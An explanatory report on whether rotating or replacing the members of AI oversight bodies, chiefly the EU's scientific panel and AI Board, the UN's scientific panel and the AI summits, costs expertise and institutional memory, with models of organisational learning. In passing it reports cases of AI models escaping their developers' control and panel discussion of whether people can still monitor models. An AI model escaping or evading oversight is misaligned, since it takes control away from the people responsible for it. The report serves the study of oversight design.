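# Does rotating membership erode the expertise and memory needed to oversee frontier AI?

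## What does it mean for an oversight body to rotate?

Rotation is the scheduled replacement of the people who hold a seat, chair, vote or post. Several bodies that oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, use some form of it. One is the scientific panel that helps the European Union enforce its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 independent experts serve renewable 24-month terms.

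The panel dates from June 2026. In its first six months it discussed cases in which AI models had escaped their developers' control. It also contributed to the questions that the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By mid-2028 its members will have spent two years learning how these companies test their models. If the Commission then replaces them with sixty equally qualified people, the new members will not know which of the companies' answers proved incomplete, why the panel pursued one concern and dropped another, or who in Brussels can get a document out of a slow company within a week. They will have to learn much of this themselves.

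Under the rules, all sixty members could leave at once, or the Commission could renew them all. How much knowledge a body loses depends on what rotates, who stays, and what kind of knowledge the departing members had.

### Five things that can rotate

When a seat rotates, its holder leaves the body entirely. Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council are states that serve two-year terms and cannot run for immediate re-election, so each state's whole delegation leaves when its term ends.

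A body loses less when only its chair or presidency rotates, because the state that hands over the role keeps its seat. EU governments take six-month turns holding the presidency of the Council, where their ministers meet. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), Ireland's presidency also chaired the November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. Aubard (2026) writes in *AI Act* that the board will in future elect its chair for two years.

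A body can rotate voting rights while everyone continues to attend its meetings. On the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the president of the New York bank always votes, and the other eleven regional presidents take turns holding four one-year votes. Those without a vote still attend and speak, so they have kept up with the committee's discussions when they regain one.

Elected offices rotate their members through term limits, which bar a person from serving beyond a set time. California limits its legislators to twelve years in total, after which they can never serve again. Most experts on an AI panel would find that a very long time to serve.

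Staff posts rotate too. *Institutional Amnesia* (Pollitt, 2000) gives an example from the European Commission, whose president, Romano Prodi, had announced that directors-general, its most senior officials, would have to change posts at least once every five years. The rule was just coming in when Pollitt wrote. An official who moves this way no longer works on the old department's subject but remains in the organisation, where former colleagues can still phone them.

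### Staggered terms, renewal and secretariats

Staggered terms end on different dates, so only part of a body leaves at once. Half of the Security Council's elected members step down each year, and every newcomer serves alongside five elected members who have already served a year. Members of the EU's scientific panel instead share a single term, and under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the replacement for a dismissed expert serves only the rest of that term.

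That makes renewal important, because only renewal could keep experienced members on the panel past 2028. The Commission may renew members repeatedly and the chair once. But because it decides on each person individually when their term ends, a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the Commission. Some bodies avoid this problem by appointing members for one long term, such as the eight years that members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve.

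The third device is a secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares a body's meetings and keeps its records. The scientific panel's secretariat is supplied jointly by two parts of the Commission, the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the Joint Research Centre, an in-house science service. Its duties under the regulation include managing conflicts of interest, monitoring compliance with the rules of procedure, processing requests from national authorities and publishing the panel's opinions. The regulation's list of duties, which is not exhaustive, does not mention briefing new members.

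### Technical expertise, procedural knowledge, institutional memory

Technical expertise here means understanding how AI models are built, tested and misused. Members and staff hold most of it, and a body can recruit it from outside. A good evaluator from a university, for example, arrives with it.

Procedural knowledge means knowing a body's rules, precedents and people, and how to get a decision from it. Written rules contain some of this knowledge. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the panel needs a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) and the backing of a third of its members to seek information from an AI company, and a simple majority to issue a formal alert about a dangerous model. With sixty members, that means 20 supporters and 31 votes. Anyone can look up these thresholds, but it takes time in the job to learn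 which 20 colleagues will back a request based on a partly proven suspicion.

Institutional memory is what a body still knows about its past cases, its decisions and the reasons for them. It can be held by people or in records. Broekema (2025) notes in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* that documents last and are easy to share, but complex lessons are hard to write down, and people are often unaware of what they know. He distinguishes losing a fact from losing an understanding, as when staff still follow a protocol but no longer know why it works or when to apply it. An AI overseer could keep a checklist of required tests for years after everyone had forgotten which near miss led to each test.

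Records can also fail on their own. Pollitt lists four ways: nobody writes the thing down, the record goes missing, nobody can get at it quickly, or it is available but nobody thinks to look. As an example of the last, a Commission official told him that archives of earlier evaluations existed, but senior people moved so often that some staff did not know about them. At OFTEL, Britain's telecommunications regulator, staff turnover was so high and record-keeping so poor that outside consultants sometimes served as the best available memory.

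An oversight body can therefore have one of the three kinds of knowledge and lack another. A new panel of skilled evaluators may have all the technical expertise it needs but no memory of past cases, while aAveteran secretariat may remember every case but be unable to judge a new test. Whether rotation does damage depends on which kinds of knowledge only the departing members had.

Confidentiality makes the question harder for AI than for most subjects. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers of the public version see the conclusions without that evidence. The EU panel faces a similar limit. When the AI Office obtains company data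 at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may see it, and they must keep it secret. Once they leave, their successors depend on the AI Office for access to the data.

### Why bodies rotate at all

When there are more states than seats, the simplest way to be fair is to take turns. The scientific panel is large enough to avoid this problem. It includes at least one national from each member state if a suitable candidate applies, and no more than three. A body of ten or fifteen people could not include every state at once. Taking turns also supports legitimacy, the belief among those affected that a body has the right to decide, because a state that expects its own turn has some reason to accept decisions made during another state's turn.

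Rotation also brings in fresh knowledge, which is an unusually strong argument for it in AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Someone who last ran tests in 2024 may have a deep understanding of models that nobody uses any more. Members who continue their own research while they serve will stay more up to date. Old lessons can also get in the way. According to the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge, the political scientist Dennis Grube suspects that some loss of memory helps governments to innovate, because memories constrain as well as enable. He says researchers do not yet know what happens when a government's memory changes.

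The remaining reason to rotate members is to prevent capture and entrenchment. Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, and entrenchment means that the same people hold on to power for its own sake. A fixed end date limits how long a company can cultivate a particular member. But the member will also soon need other work, and AI companies hire people with the skills that members have. The panel's rules bar members from working for an AI provider during their term, but the article on independence sets no waiting period afterwards.

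*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on the use of AI in policing, argues that an overseer must have concentrated technical expertise of its own because lacking it is itself a form of capture. An official who cannot check a company's test results has to take the company's word for them, so rotation guards against capture only if the newcomers can do the checking. The paper also warns that concentrating expertise and authority in one place without transparency produces a new kind of opacity, which is a reason to favour rotation.

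### What overseeing frontier AI involves

Proposals for AI oversight bodies have long included hands-on work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed audits, evaluations and licences among the possible tasks of an international organisation. In the EU, much of this is now law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Checking that they do so involves a few recurring tasks.

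One task is reading safety reports. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance, must send the AI Office a report on each model before release, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put Anthropic's August 2026 report at 186 pages, almost all of it new material. Reading such a report critically takes technical expertise above all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could also draw on memory, since it had reviewed the same section of the February report (METR, 2026). The work is also slow. For its autumn assessments, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied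 over about 11 weeks, which is about a tenth of a two-year term spent on one company.

Commissioning tests takes technical knowledge to decide what to test and procedural knowledge to word a request that will survive a challenge. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and to demand access to the model and even its source code. Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Before making one, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing. Few people have the knowledge to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect in August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes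 the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

Judging incidents depends more on memory. Under the Code of Practice, a company reports a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A technically able newcomer can follow a single report, but recognizing that it resembles something another company reported eighteen months earlier requires having been on the body at the time or finding the earlier report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that incident reporting and the improvements that should follow an incident both lag behind other parts of AI governance.

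Checking whether companies keep their promises is the oversight task that depends most on memory. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, which numbered about 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed the gap in August 2026. An overseer who served from early 2024 to early 2026 would have seen the filters announced but left before the disclosure. The EU can now make some company commitments legally binding, which gives overseers more to remember and check.

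### Rotation, departure and dismissal

People leave oversight bodies for other reasons than the calendar. In a voluntary departure they resign, retire or take a better job. In a political dismissal, those in power remove them because they want them gone. (Removal for cause is a separate matter: the EU panel's rules let the Commission dismiss an expert who breaches the duties of independence or confidentiality.)

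How members leave affects how much institutional memory the body keeps. A scheduled exit has a known date, so the body can plan a handover and recruit early. Voluntary departures come at short notice, and the people with the best offers go first. In the British civil service, the pay system pushes people out of their posts. One official told Allott that civil servants "move on to move up", because they cannot win promotion where they are. Dismissal is likely to be the most destructive, because it can remove many experienced people at once, leaves little time or goodwill for a handover, and may fall on exactly those who remember something inconvenient.

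Research on forgetting often doesn't separate rotation from other kinds of departure. *Knowledge Guardians in Informal Networks* (2024) links international organisations' difficulty retaining knowledge of their strategic errors to "high turnover", a term that covers every kind of exit. Broekema groups career moves, retirement and forced cuts under one heading. Pollitt's examples include Prodi's five-year rule, which is rotation, but also officials who moved every three years to advance their careers, and the new chief executive of a British hospital who removed all but one of its directors within 18 months. These cases show that institutions lose knowledge when people leave, but not how much they lose through planned rotation. Evidence from purges or resignations probably overstates that loss.

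Renewable terms make it even harder to tell rotation from removal. If a government declines to reappoint an expert whose findings it disliked, the official record will show that the term ended on schedule.

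## Which bodies that oversee AI rotate, and what has happened so far?

Most bodies that oversee AI are too new for any member's term to have ended. The EU's scientific panel is six months old, and the UN's is less than ten months old. Only two roles have changed hands several times on schedule: the chair of the EU's AI Board, which five countries have held since 2024, and the host of the AI summits, which Britain began in 2023. So there is some direct evidence about short-term chairs and hosts, but none yet about what happens when all the members of an expert panel leave at once. The evidence on the panels comes from their rules and how long they took to start work.

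### The European AI Board

The AI Board consists of one representative from each EU member state. It advises the Commission and national governments on how to apply the AI Act, and it adopts opinions and recommendations by simple majority when it cannot reach consensus. It has no power over companies. In August 2025, according to the European Commission, the Board and the Commission confirmed that the Code of Practice was adequate. This was probably the Board's most important decision on frontier AI. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on a warning from the scientific panel.

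Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), the Board's chair passed to a new country every six months. Hungary's term was shorter, running from the Board's second meeting on 10 December 2024 to 31 December. Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland followed with six months each. The Board met four times in 2025 and four times in 2026, so each of these four countries had two meetings to chair and could apply what it learned from the first only to the second.

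Former chairs keep their seats, which limits the damage when the chair rotates. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, each government designates its representative for three years and can renew the appointment once, so an official who joined in September 2024 could stay until 2030. After Denmark took over as chair, Poland's representative could still speak and vote, and could tell the Danes what had been tried. A change of chair interrupts only the practice of running the Board, the working relationship with its secretariat, and any work the outgoing chair had not finished.

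The AI Office keeps most of the Board's procedural knowledge. As secretariat, it convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, sends out the documents and writes the minutes. Letters to the Board go to the AI Office first. It also chairs the sub-groups, where national officials work on subjects such as technical standards and medical devices, although members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. The AI Office has no vote on the Board, but unlike any of the five chairs, it has been present at every stage of the Board's work.

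That arrangement preserves memory but makes the Board somewhat less independent, because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which the Board is supposed to advise. A chair who will run two meetings has little choice but to rely on the office to explain what the Board decided before and what it could reasonably decide next. Governments have some protection, since three of them can request an agenda item and the Board can change the agenda at the start of a meeting. Using either power well requires someone who has followed the subject for more than six months.

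The minutes could be a better substitute for experience. At the Board's meeting in March 2025, members agreed that anyone who wanted their position recorded would have to ask while speaking, according to the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). A future chair can therefore learn from the minutes which governments resisted a proposal in 2025 only if those governments asked for their positions to be recorded. At the same meeting, members said they had difficulty finding technical expertise for their national authorities. Rotation did not cause that shortage, since most of the authorities were still being set up.

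The Board had meant to replace the six-month chair sooner. Its first rules gave it until 1 January 2026 to decide how to select later chairs and how long they should serve. In March 2025 one representative proposed a sub-group to review the rules, and the Board agreed by consensus. By September an elected head looked likely from early 2026, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set to change leadership structure to elected head* for the regulatory news service MLex. Governments then failed to agree, and in November Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, expected the Board to extend the rotating system for six months and Cyprus to take the chair.

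Cyprus chaired the AI Board's March 2026 meeting, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Ireland came next, with Jean Carberry as chair. On 18 November 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. The European Commission expects the Board to first use them at its early March 2027 meeting.

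Nobody has publicly attributed the change to problems with six-month chairs. The Commission gave no explanation when it announced the change, and the minutes from March 2025 record the proposal to review the rules but not the argument for it. The closest thing to a motive is a plan Austria put forward in October 2025, which would have reduced the Commission's influence and strengthened an elected chair, as reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (2025). Austria was concerned about the balance of power between governments and the Commission. Memory may be part of that concern, since a secretariat will find it harder to steer a chair who knows the files. But Austria was one government among 27, and it was unclear at the time how many others supported the plan.

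The practical difference will still be large. At four meetings a year, a chair elected for two years will run about eight, compared with two in a six-month turn. But fewer countries will hold the post. All 27 could have chaired the Board within thirteen and a half years under six-month turns, whereas a full round of two-year terms would take 54 years, and an election does not guarantee any country a turn.

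### The EU's scientific panel and advisory forum

The scientific panel is only an adviser, like the AI Board, but it has a stronger power. It can formally warn the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. Members can start preparing such an alert on their own initiative. The AI Office can ask for more information, and has two weeks to process the alert once it is complete. It then either closes the alert or uses its powers under the AI Act, which go as far as asking the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

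If the office decides to act, the secretariat consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. An alert therefore gives particular people work that may last for months. If the panel issued one in the spring of 2028, the members who knew the case best would be a few weeks from the end of their terms, and the company would have a strong incentive to answer slowly.

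The first panel took some time to settle into its work. The European Commission appointed all 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On 9 October they held a special meeting on escaped models, which also covered self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. They first met in person on 23 November, when almost a quarter of their term had passed. That afternoon, according to the Commission, they were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

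A second panel would not have to repeat all of this, because it would inherit a secretariat, rules of procedure and a list of subjects. The first panel was not slow, given its part in questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, even if later panels needed only half as long to settle in, doing so would take three months out of every 24.

The European Commission describes most of the experts as academics. Others work for independent research organisations, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. One member, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The Commission can probably find new members with similar backgrounds in 2028, but they would have no memory of the panel's first two years.

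The regulation does little to ensure that some current members stay. When the Commission replaces a single expert mid-term, it must aim for "continuity of expertise", but the selection criteria for a whole new panel include only up-to-date knowledge, independence, impartiality and diligence, along with rules on nationality and gender balance. For each new term, the Commission also decides again how many experts it needs, after consulting the AI Board, and the reserve list of suitable candidates expires with the old term.

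The Commission could get much of the benefit of staggered terms without changing the law by renewing thirty members in 2028 and replacing the other thirty. Everyone's term would still end on the same day. Nobody will know before 2028 whether the Commission means to do this.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the AI Board the views of industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). They serve for two years, renewable once, so they must leave after four. The scientific panel has no such maximum. If the Commission renewed every current forum member in 2028 and none left early, all the appointed members would have to leave at the same time, in June 2030.

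Five organisations have permanent seats and would remain: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three standards bodies. They are likely to remember the technical and legal discussions better than the quarrels between companies and campaigners, in which they are not the main parties. A four-year limit is easier to justify for the forum than for the scientific panel, because the forum's members are there partly to represent interests, which new members can do from their first day.

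The forum's terms do not seem to have been planned mainly for continuity. On 16 November 2026 the members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera and Catarina Nunes Santos to co-chair the forum for the next two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. That takes them to November 2028, but the members' current terms end about five months earlier, so both will need the Commission to renew their membership to finish their time as co-chairs. This could help continuity, because it gives the Commission a good reason to keep two people who know how the forum works.

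The chairs have started to share what they know across the three EU bodies. The chairs of the AI Board and the scientific panel briefed the forum on 16 November, and two days later the panel's chair and one of the forum's co-chairs briefed the Board. Jean Carberry, the Board's chair, may not be involved for long, since the Board will have a newly elected chair by its next meeting. The AI Office works with all three bodies throughout. Much of the advisers' institutional memory will therefore depend on that office, which makes turnover among its own staff more serious.

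### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and no authority over companies or governments. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), its main task is to summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. It can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

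The AI panel's first members all serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Unless the Assembly reappoints some of them, the next panel will include nobody who worked on the earlier reports. At the same meeting, the Assembly filled only two of the eleven seats on the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects the UN's own agencies. Those two inspectors will start five-year terms in January 2027 alongside colleagues who already know the work.

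The timing of the panel's reports would make replacing all its members in 2029 more awkward. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. If later Dialogues also take place in the middle of the year, the 2029 report will be due a few months after all 40 terms expire. A new panel would have to write it in a hurry, or the old one would have to leave a draft.

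The first panel did something similar. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, less than five months after the members were appointed. It covered seven areas and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to IISD (2026), a think tank that follows UN negotiations. The forty members had never worked together as a body, so the report's speed and breadth are modest evidence that replacing all of a panel's members at once need not stop it from working. But summarising published research takes much less institutional memory than checking whether companies have kept their promises.

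UN officials can preserve some of the panel's procedural knowledge. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. All three will still exist in 2029, and their staff may remember how the selection worked. But the United Nations presents the report as the work of the panel, whose members serve independently of any government, company or institution. If those members leave without recording why they trusted one study over another, officials who only supported them may be unable to reconstruct the reasons.

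In February 2026, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and deal with differences of opinion, and then to publish the procedures. He was talking about trust, but a new panel could also start from the published procedures in 2029.

The appointments were more contentious than the panel's creation. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said it would not cede authority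 over AI to international bodies open to the influence of authoritarian regimes.

Ukraine had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated but otherwise supported the panel. According to the information available to Ukraine, he had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Ukrainian delegate called this a potential conflict of interest.

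The United States objected to the UN doing this work at all, so different rotation rules would not have satisfied it, but they could have reduced Ukraine's problem. Because the Assembly appointed all 40 members from one list, a government with doubts about a single nominee had to accept the whole list, reject it, or abstain. Mexico's delegate regretted that the vote covered the whole list. With staggered terms, governments would argue more often but about fewer seats each time, and most of the panel could keep working meanwhile.

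### A report that has kept its chair

The International AI Safety Report does much the same job as the UN panel, but it has kept the same chair and permanent staff. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, has chaired it ever since. Britain's AI Security Institute has supplied the secretariat throughout. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The lead writers and many of the contributors have changed between editions.

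Keeping Bengio as chair makes it easier to build each edition on the last. He knows which claims the contributors disputed in 2024 and how the evidence has changed since, and readers can compare three reports with the same chair and purpose. It is hard to say how much this continuity has improved the reports, because nobody has produced the same report under a rotating chair. But critics associate the report with one man, who is well known for his warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and governments that find him too alarmed, or not alarmed enough, have no set date when they can expect a new chair.

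Bengio also connects bodies that have no formal link, letting them draw on the same experience even though none of their rules provides for it. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and is one of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel. He also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Mila, which he founded. This may have helped the UN panel start quickly, since he had already overseen two full reports on a similar subject.

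The benefits have limits. Bengio is not allowed to pass confidential company information from the EU panel to the UN one. The informal continuity also depends on him. If he gave up his public roles, three bodies would lose an experienced member at about the same time, including the one designed to have a stable chair.

### The AI summits

The summits have no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff. A different government hosts each one, chooses its title and sets its main focus. Each host therefore shapes its summit far more than a six-month chair shapes the AI Board.

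| Date | Host | Title | Main subject | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; agreement on a scientific report |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plans for a network of AI safety institutes |
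| February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Declaration by about 60 countries, without the US and Britain; a fund for public-interest AI |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Development, access to AI and public benefit | Declaration by more than 80 countries, including the US and China; voluntary company pledges on usage data and testing in more languages |

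Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The word "safety" disappeared from the title after the first summit, and by the third, safety was one concern among many. The change of host explains much of this. France wanted to promote investment and its own AI industry. It chose its title and five themes during 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so the new American government cannot have caused those choices. India wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries. The wider agenda benefited those countries, many of which had played little part in the early discussions of catastrophic risk.

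Britain co-hosted the summit in Seoul after holding its own, and India co-chaired the one in Paris before holding its own. In both handovers, the new agenda had a lot in common with the old one. The agenda changed most between Seoul and Paris, which had no host in common. Four summits are far too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if an overlap between hosts helps to preserve an agenda.

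World politics explains what governments were willing to sign better than rotation does. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration. In Delhi, the United States did sign, but the text was voluntary and committed signatories to little, and the American delegation again rejected global governance of AI. The US vote against the UN panel the same month fits this pattern, since the panel had fixed three-year terms and no rotating host.

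Britain is an even better test because it was the government most attached to the original agenda. A few days after the Paris summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed the institute's focus to security and crime. No change of host forced it to do so. If Britain had hosted every summit since 2023, safety would probably have stayed higher on the agenda than it did in Paris and Delhi, but the later summits would still have differed from the first.

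Other meetings now compete to cover the same subject. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in mid-2026 when the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies into its leaders' summit in France, the UN gathered all 193 member states for the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and the International Telecommunication Union held its own summit. A government that wants to raise AI safety no longer has to wait for the right host, but it does have to decide which meeting to rely on for a record of what the others agreed.

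The Seoul safety commitments are the clearest case of something getting lost when the summit changed hosts. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. The companies were to publish their plans in time for the next summit, in France, and the obvious job for the new host was to report which of them had done so.

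The Paris declaration noted the companies' commitments but did not assess whether they had kept them. The evaluator METR tracked published safety policies instead, and in 2025 it found them at twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Some of the policies were much vaguer than others. The Delhi summit produced new pledges on different subjects, and a company that had ignored the old ones faced no formal consequence.

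France might have let the matter drop under any arrangement, given its priorities, but it also lapsed because nobody had the job of following up on the Seoul commitments. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the first summit, survived every change of host because it had a chair and a secretariat whose job was to produce the next edition. The commitments' central idea, that a company should write down in advance how it will handle severe risks, has lasted best in the EU's Code of Practice, where companies that sign the safety chapter must write such a framework and follow it.

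## What does a body lose and gain when members leave?

Staggered terms keep a body from losing all its members' experience at once. Suppose members serve three years and cannot stay on. If they all start and leave together, as the UN panel's members are due to in 2029, their average experience rises from zero to three years, then falls back to zero when new members replace them. If a third leave each year instead, the average stays between one and two years, because members have served zero, one and two years just after a changeover, and one, two and three years just before the next.

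Over time both bodies average a year and a half. Staggering removes both the low point and the high point without changing the average.

The same holds for memory of a particular event. Suppose a company made the body a promise two years ago, and the body now wants to know whether the company kept it. In the staggered body, a third of the current members were there when the promise was made, no matter when the question comes up. In the other body, all of them were there if the question comes up in the last year of the term, and none were if it comes up earlier.

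Whether a staggered body is better depends on how many members need to remember. It is better if one member who remembers the case well can brief the rest, because it always has such a member. But members who know the case first hand are never a majority. On a staggered panel of sixty with three-year terms and the voting rules of the EU's scientific panel, twenty members would remember the promise, just enough to request information from the company. To issue a formal alert, they would need the votes of eleven colleagues who had only heard about it.

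If members serve three-year terms, nobody who was present at an event is still serving three years later, whether the terms are staggered or all end together. With staggered terms, members can still pass on what happened, because every newcomer works alongside people who have served one and two years. Members who all leave together never sit in a meeting with their successors.

### What renewal adds

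Renewal raises members' average experience. If half of the members who finish a first term stay for a second and final one, there will be one second-term member for every two first-term members in the long run. A third of the seats will then belong to people who began their current term with three years' experience.

| Three-year terms | Lowest average experience | Highest average experience | Average over time | Members present at an event two years ago |
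|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms end together, nobody stays on | 0 years | 3 years | 1.5 years | None for two years, then all |
| A third of terms end each year, nobody stays on | 1 year | 2 years | 1.5 years | A third at all times |
| All terms end together, half of first-term members stay on | 1 year | 4 years | 2.5 years | A third for two years, then all |
| A third of terms end each year, half of first-term members stay on | 2 years | 3 years | 2.5 years | Five ninths at all times |

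A body whose terms all end together can match the lowest average experience of a staggered body, one year, if the appointing authority reappoints half of its first-term members. But only staggered terms guarantee that experienced members overlap with new ones, whatever the authority decides.

Renewing members' terms brings in fewer new people. Without renewal, every seat gets a new member every three years. If half the members stay on, only two thirds of the seats do. Whether this is a loss depends on what newcomers bring. The table measures only years of service, which assumes that more experience is always better and that newcomers bring no useful knowledge.

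### Why some turnover can help

The classic case for newcomers comes from a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). It models an organisation of 50 people trying to form correct beliefs about a world with 30 features, each either 1 or −1. Each person starts with random beliefs about some features and no opinion on the rest. The organisation also has its own set of beliefs, which March calls the code. The code represents the organisation's procedures, norms and rules, and starts out blank. For an AI overseer, it would include test checklists, precedents and the usual way of reading a company's safety report.

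In each round, wherever a person disagrees with the code, they adopt its view with a fixed probability. At the same time, the code shifts towards the majority view among the people who are right about more features than it is. Nobody in the simulation observes the world directly, so people can improve only by copying the code, including its mistakes, and the code can improve only by copying people who disagree with it.

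If nobody leaves and the world stays the same, everyone ends up agreeing with the organisation's code, or shared beliefs, and learning stops even where those beliefs are wrong. March found that organisations ended up knowing more when people adopted the code slowly, because dissenters kept their views long enough for the correct ones to enter the code.

He then gave each person a chance of leaving in every round and replaced those who left with people holding random beliefs. The average person's knowledge fell sharply. Turnover made the code worse when people conformed slowly, but a moderate amount improved it when they conformed fast. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they improved the code because their beliefs were different. Most of what the longer-serving members knew was already in the code, whereas a recruit was occasionally right about something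 the code had wrong.

Turnover matters most when the world changes. March gave each of the 30 features of his simulated world a 2% chance of flipping every round. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then sank to the level of chance, because once everyone agreed, no one was left to challenge outdated beliefs. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving every round, the code stayed moderately accurate. At that rate, a member stays ten rounds on average, and about six flips occur in that time.

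That is a good argument for rotation in a subject as unsettled as AI, but turnover only partly offsets the effects of faster change. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the problem to one member and one belief, which can be solved exactly. The best rate of turnover rises as the world changes faster. With both learning rates set at one half and a 2% chance each round that the world is redrawn at random, the best chance of replacing the member is about 14%, and the member is then right about 75% of the time. If the world has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the best turnover is about 26%, but the member is right only about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

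Neither model gives a term length, because a round does not correspond to any number of months. Both also leave out several things that matter to an oversight body.

Unlike the simulated recruits, real ones are not drawn at random. March notes that hiring people who already think like the code would greatly reduce the benefit. The European Commission will choose the next members of its scientific panel, mostly from the same academic fields if the first panel is a guide. An appointing body also tends to judge people qualified more readily when they share its assumptions. Replacing members with similar people would lose just as much experience and bring little of the benefit.

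March's code also identifies the better-informed people automatically, which a real panel cannot do. When a new member objects to a standard test, longer-serving colleagues must work out whether the objection is right, and the members best placed to do so may have just left. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the simulation and also found that low levels of turnover help. When the world changes quickly, his results favour choosing policymakers for their recent performance rather than their seniority. For an AI panel, that would mean giving the role of rapporteur to whoever has judged recent models best, even if they joined last year.

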